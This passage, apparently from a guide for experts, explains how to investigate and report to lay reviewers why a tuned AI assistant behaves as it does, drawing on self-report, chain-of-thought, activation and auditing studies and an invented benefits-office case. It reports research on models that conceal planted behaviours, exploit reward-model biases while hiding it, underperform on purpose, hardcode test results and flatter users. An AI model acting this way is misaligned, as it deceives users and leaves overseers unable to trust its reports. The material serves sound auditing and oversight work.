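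Experiments like this can recover much of what a model learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 invented characters. One character, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight for each attribute, from −100 to +100, so a character was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices for each character and calculated which weights would best explain them. These estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the original weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

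But these researchers already knew where the weights came from. For an ordinary product, the same calculation would show how the model chooses, but not what in its training caused this.

Testing other companies' models can help narrow down the cause. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models from six developers on nine sets of tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, broken down by school or university subject. The other models' average rates predicted which subjects a given model would do worst in, with a mean correlation of 0.67 on this test and 0.53 across all nine. So if the city's housing assistant bluffs on the same questions as other companies' models, there is less reason to blame something unique to its developer's reward. The reward could still be responsible, since developers may reward similar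 things.

This comparison reveals more about some behaviours than others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that in tests of knowledge of different subjects, about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. In tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, the share reached about 97%.

### Asking the model about itself

Plunkett and colleagues also asked their tuned models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models' answers to the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the tuned models were not just guessing from general knowledge. After the researchers trained the tuned models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

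Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.54 means 29% and one of 0.74 means 55%, so even the trained reports left almost half the variation unexplained.

Other experiments suggest that models can report something about themselves. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted that behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a very small adjustment to a model is enough for it to describe a behaviour it has learned, but the internal pattern responsible is specific to one domain. A model that correctly reports a preference for risky investments may therefore be unable to report a habit of flattery.

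Plunkett and colleagues had just trained the preferences into the model, and they told it which five attributes to report on. Reviewers usually ask about habits that nobody deliberately taught. Blandfort and Pawar came closer to this situation by asking models to predict tendencies the models already had.

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
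| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

If models had special knowledge of their own tendencies, the result in the second row should be better than those in the third and fourth, but it isn't. Larger and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

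The answers were also too favourable. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject. Models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six sets of tests where a high rate is harmful. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves a little less weight than the correlations.

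Tuning changes a model's weights in response to scores, but the model keeps no record of those scores to consult later. Its original training text, however, contains a lot about how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar think models draw on this general picture when they describe themselves.

If the hospital board asks its assistant whether it agrees too readily with relatives, the board can learn almost nothing from a "no", and a "yes" may be false. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. If a reviewer had equal numbers of both kinds of model, about a third of these admissions would be false.

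Shenoy and colleagues also came closest to asking a model about an undisclosed reward. They used a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases of reward models and to conceal this. Asked 100 general questions, it admitted to 2 of these behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it. But it never stated the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores from reward models. A regulator with this list would know some of the behaviours but would still have to work out what caused them.

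Most add-ons of this kind learn from behaviours that researchers planted on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended side effects instead. They collected 213 publicly available tuned models and tested them on 1,523 safety prompts. A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the add-on was trained to predict how each tuned model's average score differed from the original model's. The method worked to some extent on models and safety categories outside its training data. It still requires the original model and covers only changes in safety.

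### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can check this by planting an influence and seeing whether the text reveals it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes such a test on three small models. The researchers first record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added line stating that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the added line probably caused the switch, and the researchers can examine whether the reasoning reflects the line's influence.

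A model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites earlier findings that hints can shift a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions them. It proposes rerunning the model from different points in the reasoning to find where its answers begin to favour the hint. In the hospital's case, the daughter might mention that her brother, a doctor, favours stopping dialysis. The assistant's reasoning might discuss only the patient's comfort, even though the brother's opinion changed the answer.

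Researchers disagree about how strongly such an omission suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check without having relied on it. Searching the reasoning for the word "brother" would therefore be a poor test of whether the model relied on that detail. The expert should instead delete the mention of the brother from the daughter's message and see whether the answer changes.

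Even perfectly faithful reasoning would explain only the reply in front of the board, and not the training behind it.

### Why a fluent answer is so misleading

A model's own explanation is probably the evidence in this field most likely to mislead a layperson. This is a judgement, because none of these experiments tested lay readers.

A reply beginning "I try to balance empathy with accuracy" reads like eyewitness testimony, but judges' and board members' long experience of weighing testimony doesn't transfer to it. Consistency makes a human witness more credible, whereas Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were consistent when repeated but consistently poor. A matching account from a second assistant is also weak corroboration, because both may be repeating the same general picture of AI assistants.

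The tuning under investigation also shapes the model's explanation of itself. If training taught the bank's chatbot to reassure people, it may also reassure a worried judge who asks about its training. And because raters often prefer direct, confident replies, the model may have learned to explain itself confidently even when it has no basis for confidence. A well-written explanation in plain English can seem to settle the board's question in a way that a list of internal components would not.

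An expert who includes a model's explanation of its own behaviour in her report should label it as a reply to a prompt and put the measured behaviour beside it. "The assistant stated that it would correct a relative's mistake; in our tests it did so in 40 of 100 conversations" (an invented example) is much harder to misread than the assistant's statement alone.

### Reading the model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Tuning changes these numbers, so they may contain traces of what the developer rewarded.

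*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find such traces. The researchers tuned small models with known feedback and trained a probe, a simple predictor, to estimate that feedback from the models' activations. In one task, the reward was based on the emotional tone of the text. People had rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the reward was the sum of the ratings divided by five. The researchers compared activations for sentences such as "That movie was great" with those for versions ending in "okay" and "awful". They trained the probe on the distances from the neutral version, then checked its estimates against the true reward.

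Someone first has to sort the sentences according to the reward, as in the toxicity experiments. An expert could therefore use a probe to test for a suspected reward, but not to discover one that nobody suspects.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needed no such guess. They ran 10,000 unrelated pieces of text through a model before and after tuning, and calculated

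difference = average of (activations after tuning − activations before tuning)

for the first five tokens. Standard tools can turn this difference into related words. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

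An AI investigator given these results identified the broad purpose of the tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best investigator that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. However, each of the 33 models had learned only one narrow thing. The investigators failed when an equal amount of unrelated text was mixed in during tuning, and ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace. Commercial assistants go through broad tuning of that kind, so this method probably wouldn't reveal their rewards. Like reconstructing the reward, it also requires the model from before tuning.

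A third approach produces answers in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tasks.

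However, an oracle may answer correctly without detecting anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If an oracle reports that the hospital's assistant was "supporting a relative's decision", it may only have recovered the daughter's message. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this problem by tuning models on facts about 100 fictional people, then giving the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the openly available models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

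These results show that oracles can extract some hidden knowledge, but they are wrong far more often than right on this test. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. A judge has the same problem with an oracle's answer as with a self-explanation, and may trust the oracle's answer more because it seems to come from inside the model.

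### How often investigators succeed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many of these tools on the same task. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, or trying to make them emotionally attached. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

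Sheshadri and colleagues report that the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used only the model's inputs and outputs. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their add-on and 53% for the next-best tool. Given the 58.0% above, the add-on's lead may be much smaller than six percentage points.

The tools that read or alter the models' internals had mixed results. For a quarter of the models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for another quarter and lowered the rate by almost 4 points for the remaining half. One tool, meant to make models more honest, brought the overall rate down to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those faults.

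Internal tools helped in some cases. The investigator found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But a useful clue didn't always lead to a correct guess. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

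Using chat alone, the investigator reliably found some behaviours, including flattery and attempts to create emotional attachment. This is encouraging for the official investigating the companionship app. Deference to mistaken users was harder to find. The investigator identified it in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 when it also had summaries of automated test conversations. The same summaries reduced the number of runs in which it found a behaviour related to animal welfare from 60 to 37, apparently because it relied on them too heavily and explored less on its own.

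These percentages do not estimate how often an investigation of a real product would succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow tuning, which may make it easier to find than one that emerged from months of mixed rewards. Their main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger model or a human expert might use the same tools better.

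The scoring is also more lenient than a court would be. An expert who gave a judge ten possible explanations, only one of them correct, would not be much help. The investigator only had to name the behaviour, not its cause in training, and the official investigating the companionship app probably already suspected the behaviour from parents' complaints.

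## Testing the explanation and writing it for a non-technical reviewer

An expert who understands a model's behaviour well can still give a hospital board the wrong idea of it. Board members may find her report clear and helpful but learn little from it. Before handing it over, she should check that her evidence supports her claims and that a layperson can use them to predict what the model will do.

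### What laypeople take from explanations

The closest research uses simpler systems whose rewards the researchers knew. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. The study excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group was given no explanation of the agent's choices. A second saw "reward bars", which showed how many points of each type the agent expected from each option. A third saw heat maps of the objects that most affected those estimates, and a fourth saw both.

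Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The reward bars also helped people notice that the agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting allies even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight participants who pointed out this flaw had seen the bars.

But no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with neither predicted best. Some people with both tried to take everything into account, while someone with neither could use a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to give the right answer. A reader who can describe a system well may still be unable to predict what it will do.

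Rewards with many parts are hard to understand even when people can see every part. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood a reward less well, and worked harder, when it had more features. Showing people the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, but giving them all the information increased their workload. Combining features into broader ones was the next best approach and reduced the workload for complex rewards. A developer that discloses forty rubric criteria could group them under headings such as "accuracy" and "pleasing the user" and give the total weight for each.

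Grouping can also hide things that matter. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated summaries of a reward by maximising

information about the reward − β × detail in the summary

where a larger β produces a simpler summary. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) In one experiment, 51 people saw summaries of a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and +1 points. They ranked features of the grid by importance and planned the route that would earn the most points. The less accurately a summary reflected the true points, the worse they did. The correlations in two versions of the grid were −0.83 and −0.97 for the ranking, and −0.68 and −0.63 for the route. More detailed summaries took more effort, although this was statistically clear in only one version.

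In a similar experiment with colours, 47 people were again worse at ranking features when the summary was less accurate, but the researchers found no significant effect on the participants' routes. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, treats knowing what a reward favours and knowing what behaviour follows from it as separate parts of understanding, so an expert should test both.

### Explanations that satisfy without informing

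*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 189 US residents chose the age at which invented people should start claiming Social Security. During practice, one group received useful explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another received empty ones, such as that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits. The rest received none.

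In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The useful explanations clearly beat the empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation was statistically significant only for participants' bonus payments, not for the error in years. People given empty explanations were still about as satisfied with the AI agent as those given useful ones.

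Explanations of tuned models can be uninformative. For example, "The chatbot reassures customers because its training made reassuring replies more likely" would be true of almost any chatbot that reassures customers, whatever its developer rewarded.

Extra information can also reduce understanding. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds of explanation. The managers rated the dashboard higher with any of the three. They also judged five factual statements about each dashboard, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". When the explanation was a list of the system's ranking criteria, the average number of correct answers fell from 2.73 to 2.17 among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest, and from 2.48 to 2.04 among those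 who rated it highest. Everyone saw the unexplained dashboard first, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop, but it can't be the whole reason, because a list of important features raised the score of the managers who rated their knowledge highest.

A reviewer's feeling of having understood an explanation is weak evidence that they did. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations increased 128 people's trust and their sense of understanding, and those whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust. People rated themselves, so the results can't show whether their understanding improved. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Some participants ignored explanations when they felt confident about the topic. A judge who is already sure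 that chatbots flatter people may also ignore an expert's evidence.

Giving arguments on both sides may help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw with the problem | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
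|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the written reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, so the table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised that rate by about 4 points. Each group had only 25 people, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. But participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided one 72%, so an expert who relied on readers' ratings would probably have picked the wrong format.

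### Four grades of claim

An expert can give each claim about a behaviour and its cause one of four grades, so that readers are less likely to overestimate her evidence.

| Grade | What she may write | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "The model does this under these conditions." | Repeated tests of a named version, with a comparison that differs in one respect |
| Linked to tuning | "Tuning made this more common." | The same tests on the model before and after tuning, or on two versions that differ only in their tuning |
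| Consistent with a given reward | "This reward would produce the pattern we found, and the main rival explanation would not." | A test for which the two explanations predict different results, with the predictions written down beforehand |
| Confirmed by the reward or data | "The developer's training rewarded this, and the reward helped to cause it." | The actual reward or preference data, a two-way counterfactual test of whether it favours the behaviour, and an experiment showing that changing it changes the behaviour |

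Each grade also requires the evidence for the grades above it in the table. The grades don't cover what the developer intended or whether a reply was justified, though a reviewer who asks "why" may mean either.

The third grade is the easiest to abuse, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. The expert therefore has to name a rival explanation and find a case where the two predict different behaviour.

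The fourth grade is strict because reading the data can mislead a reviewer, as it would have with OLMo 3. If a developer supplies scores but nobody retrains the model, the expert can write that the reward favoured the behaviour, but not that the reward caused it. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery does not meet this grade because OpenAI did not report such retraining.

### A worked example: the benefits-office assistant

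In this invented case, a benefits office uses an AI assistant to answer callers' questions. A charity complains that the assistant confirms callers' mistaken beliefs about what they can claim, and the office's review panel asks an expert why.

The expert writes 200 eligibility questions with clear answers in the office's rules. She words each question in two ways. In one, the caller asks, "Can I claim if my partner works?" In the other, the caller states a mistaken belief, "My partner works, so I can't claim, can I?" She sends each wording once to the current version of the assistant and once to the March version, each time in a new conversation. Two benefits officers then mark the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

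| Version | Wrong answers with the belief | Wrong answers without it | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 68 of 200 (34%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 25 points | about 17 to 33 |
| March | 24 of 200 (12%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 4 points | about −2 to 10 |

If she repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. She calculates each interval as

gap ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/200 + q(1 − q)/200 )

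where p and q are the shares of wrong answers with and without the belief. For the current version, p is 0.34 and q is 0.09, so the square root is 0.039 and the margin is 7.7 points. The formula treats the two sets of questions as unrelated. Since they are the same questions in different words, comparing them pair by pair would usually give a narrower interval.

The interval for the current version is well above zero, so the expert can grade the behaviour as observed. To judge whether tuning changed it, she needs an interval for the change itself. It isn't enough that the current gap is clearly above zero and the March gap is not, because gaps of 7 points (1 to 13) and 5 points (−1 to 11) would show the same pattern with hardly any change between versions. The gap grew by 21 points, from 4 to 25, and combining the two margins gives an interval of about 11 to 31, so the increase is very unlikely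 to be chance.

She still has to rule out causes other than tuning. She gave both versions the same instructions and the same copy of the rules, and the supplier confirms in writing that both started from the same pre-trained model and that only the tuning differed. The claim therefore reaches the second grade, linked to tuning, although this depends partly on the supplier's word. Without that confirmation, she could link the behaviour only to the update.

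The sentence "It was rewarded for pleasing users" goes further than this evidence. The supervised examples, rather than a reward, could have caused the behaviour, as they did in Wichers and colleagues' small model. If a reward was responsible, it may not have favoured pleasing people. Raters may have preferred short replies, and "Yes, that's right" is shorter than a correction. Many readers would also take the sentence to mean that the supplier wanted an assistant that tells callers what they want to hear.

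The expert tested the idea with 100 mistaken beliefs that callers would welcome ("I can claim") and 100 that they would not ("I can't claim"). She wrote down her predictions before the test. If training had rewarded pleasing callers, she expected the assistant to confirm the welcome mistakes more often. If the assistant had learned a general habit of agreement from examples, she expected little difference. It gave 35 wrong answers to callers with welcome beliefs and 33 to callers with unwelcome ones. When callers stated no belief, it gave nine wrong answers on each half of the questions.

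The difference of 2 points has an interval of about −11 to 15. The result doesn't support the claim that the assistant was rewarded for pleasing users, but it doesn't rule it out, because the interval is wide and callers may like an assistant that agrees with them even when the news is bad. So the claim stays at the second grade.

### The statement the reviewer reads

The panel needs about half a page. The expert can put the questions, formulas and intervals in an annex for the supplier's own expert to check.

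> The assistant often confirms callers' mistaken beliefs about benefits. We asked it 200 questions about eligibility, each in two ways. It gave 18 wrong answers when the caller simply asked, and 68 when the caller first stated a mistaken belief. That is 25 more wrong answers per 100 questions, though allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 17 and 33. When we ran the same test on the March version, stating a mistaken belief added only about 4 wrong answers per 100, which could be chance. We gave both versions the same instructions and the same copy of the rules, and the supplier tells us that they differ only in the last part of their training, which teaches the assistant how to reply. We therefore believe that changes to this training made the problem worse, but we do not know which change was responsible. The supplier may have rewarded replies that callers liked, or replies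 that were short, or it may have trained the assistant on examples in which callers were nearly always right. We also do not know whether the supplier knew about the problem. We have asked what it changed, and how its training scores a reply that confirms a mistaken belief compared with one that corrects it, which would show whether the training rewarded the mistake. To confirm the cause, the supplier would also have to retrain the assistant without the suspected change and repeat our test. Until the supplier has fixed the problem, a member of staff should check the assistant's answers about eligibility before callers rely on them.

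The statement starts with what the assistant does because the panel can act on that without knowing the cause. It includes rival explanations so that the panel doesn't come up with its own and treat it as a finding. The expert leaves out the comparison of welcome and unwelcome beliefs because it was inconclusive, but she should report it in the annex.

The request is small enough for the supplier to answer. The list of changes would show whether the supplier altered the supervised examples, the rewards or both. The expert would write one reply confirming each of the 200 mistaken beliefs and one correcting it, so the supplier would have to return only 400 scores from each reward signal. If the confirming replies usually scored higher, she would edit confirming replies to correct the belief, and correcting replies to confirm it, to check that the confirmation itself raised the scores.

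### Common faults

A reviewer who receives someone else's explanation can look for these four faults.

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intention given as cause | "It agrees with callers because the supplier designed it to be supportive." | The only evidence is a policy or a statement of aims. |
| One plausible story with no rival | "It was rewarded for pleasing users." | The expert doesn't name another explanation or a result that would have changed her mind. |
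| False precision | "34.0% of callers get wrong answers." | The figure has no range, and the report doesn't describe the questions behind it. |
| Technical detail in place of an answer | "Optimisation against a learned preference model shifted probability towards agreement." | The reviewer can't use it to predict anything the assistant will do. |

A supplier's written instructions don't prove what the training rewarded. Even if the supplier told its raters to prefer replies that correct callers' mistakes, the training may not have rewarded corrections. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior* reports that annotators often override what the written rules suggest, and that different models learn very different ways of ranking values such as helpfulness and safety. Bad behaviour doesn't prove neglect either. Chan points out that a model may follow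 its model spec poorly because the behaviour is hard to train, even if the developer made an effort.

To check whether an expert has overlooked a rival explanation, a reviewer can ask her which results would have supported her explanation and which would have counted against it. In the benefits case, 50 wrong answers for welcome beliefs and 18 for unwelcome ones would have supported the explanation that the model was rewarded for pleasing callers. If the expert would have drawn the same conclusion from 35 and 33, she hasn't tested her explanation.

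The figure of 34.0% is too precise, and it is wrong for callers in general because it covers only those who state a mistaken belief. If one caller in ten does this and the assistant gives wrong answers to 9% of the others, the overall share of wrong answers is 0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 9%, or about 12%.

Technical detail is harder for a layperson to challenge because it may be true. She can test whether it explains the behaviour by replacing the behaviour with its opposite. If the explanation is that tuning "shifted probability towards agreement", she can change "agreement" to "disagreement". The new sentence would explain an argumentative assistant equally well, so the original doesn't explain why this assistant agrees with callers.

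### Checking that the reviewer understood

None of these studies tested judges, regulators or ethics boards reading about an undisclosed reward. A format that worked in an experiment may not work for an expert's readers, so she should test her own statement.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests of whether someone understands a robot's reward. The person describes in her own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant factors from a list that includes irrelevant ones, chooses the best of several examples of behaviour, and demonstrates the best behaviour herself. The paper describes a planned experiment and reports no results, but an expert can adapt the tests. She could ask a panel member to write a question the benefits assistant is likely to answer wrongly, and then send it to the assistant several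 times.

She can also ask the panel member to make predictions about new cases. For each prediction below, the panel member answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

| Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A caller who writes "My savings rule me out, don't they?", when they don't, is more likely to get a wrong answer than one who just asks about savings. | Yes |
| Most callers who state a mistaken belief will get a wrong answer. | No, about a third will |
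| Callers who state no belief will always get the right answer. | No, about one in eleven got a wrong one |
| If the office goes back to the March version, fewer callers who state a mistaken belief will get wrong answers. | Yes |
| The assistant will confirm mistaken beliefs about parking permits as often as those about benefits. | Can't tell, because the expert tested only benefits |
| If the supplier stops using callers' ratings in training, the next version will correct callers more often. | Can't tell, because the cause is unknown |

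Someone guessing at random would have less than a 2% chance of getting at least five of the six right. But a panel member might do well because she already distrusts chatbots. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted some of the agent's decisions correctly. The expert should therefore ask the same questions before and after the panel member reads the statement, or compare her answers with those of a colleague who hasn't read it.

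The expert should also check the predictions against the assistant itself. To test the prediction about savings, she could write 50 new questions and send each one with and without a mistaken belief. If the belief made no difference to the answers, her explanation would be wrong for savings, even though the panel member had understood it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) similarly points out that the usual tests of explanations may show whether people can predict a model or spot its errors, but don't directly show whether they understood the explanation.

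A wrong answer can show which part of the statement to rewrite. A panel member who answers "yes" to the prediction about callers' ratings has probably decided that the supplier rewarded pleasing callers, so the expert should clarify the paragraph on unknown causes. If she answers "no" to the prediction about parking permits, she may think the tests covered more than they did.

A judge is unlikely to answer test questions about an expert's report, so the expert can instead test it on a few people with backgrounds similar to the judge's before submitting it, and rewrite any part that several of them misread. She should then test the new version on different people, because the first group may remember the answers.
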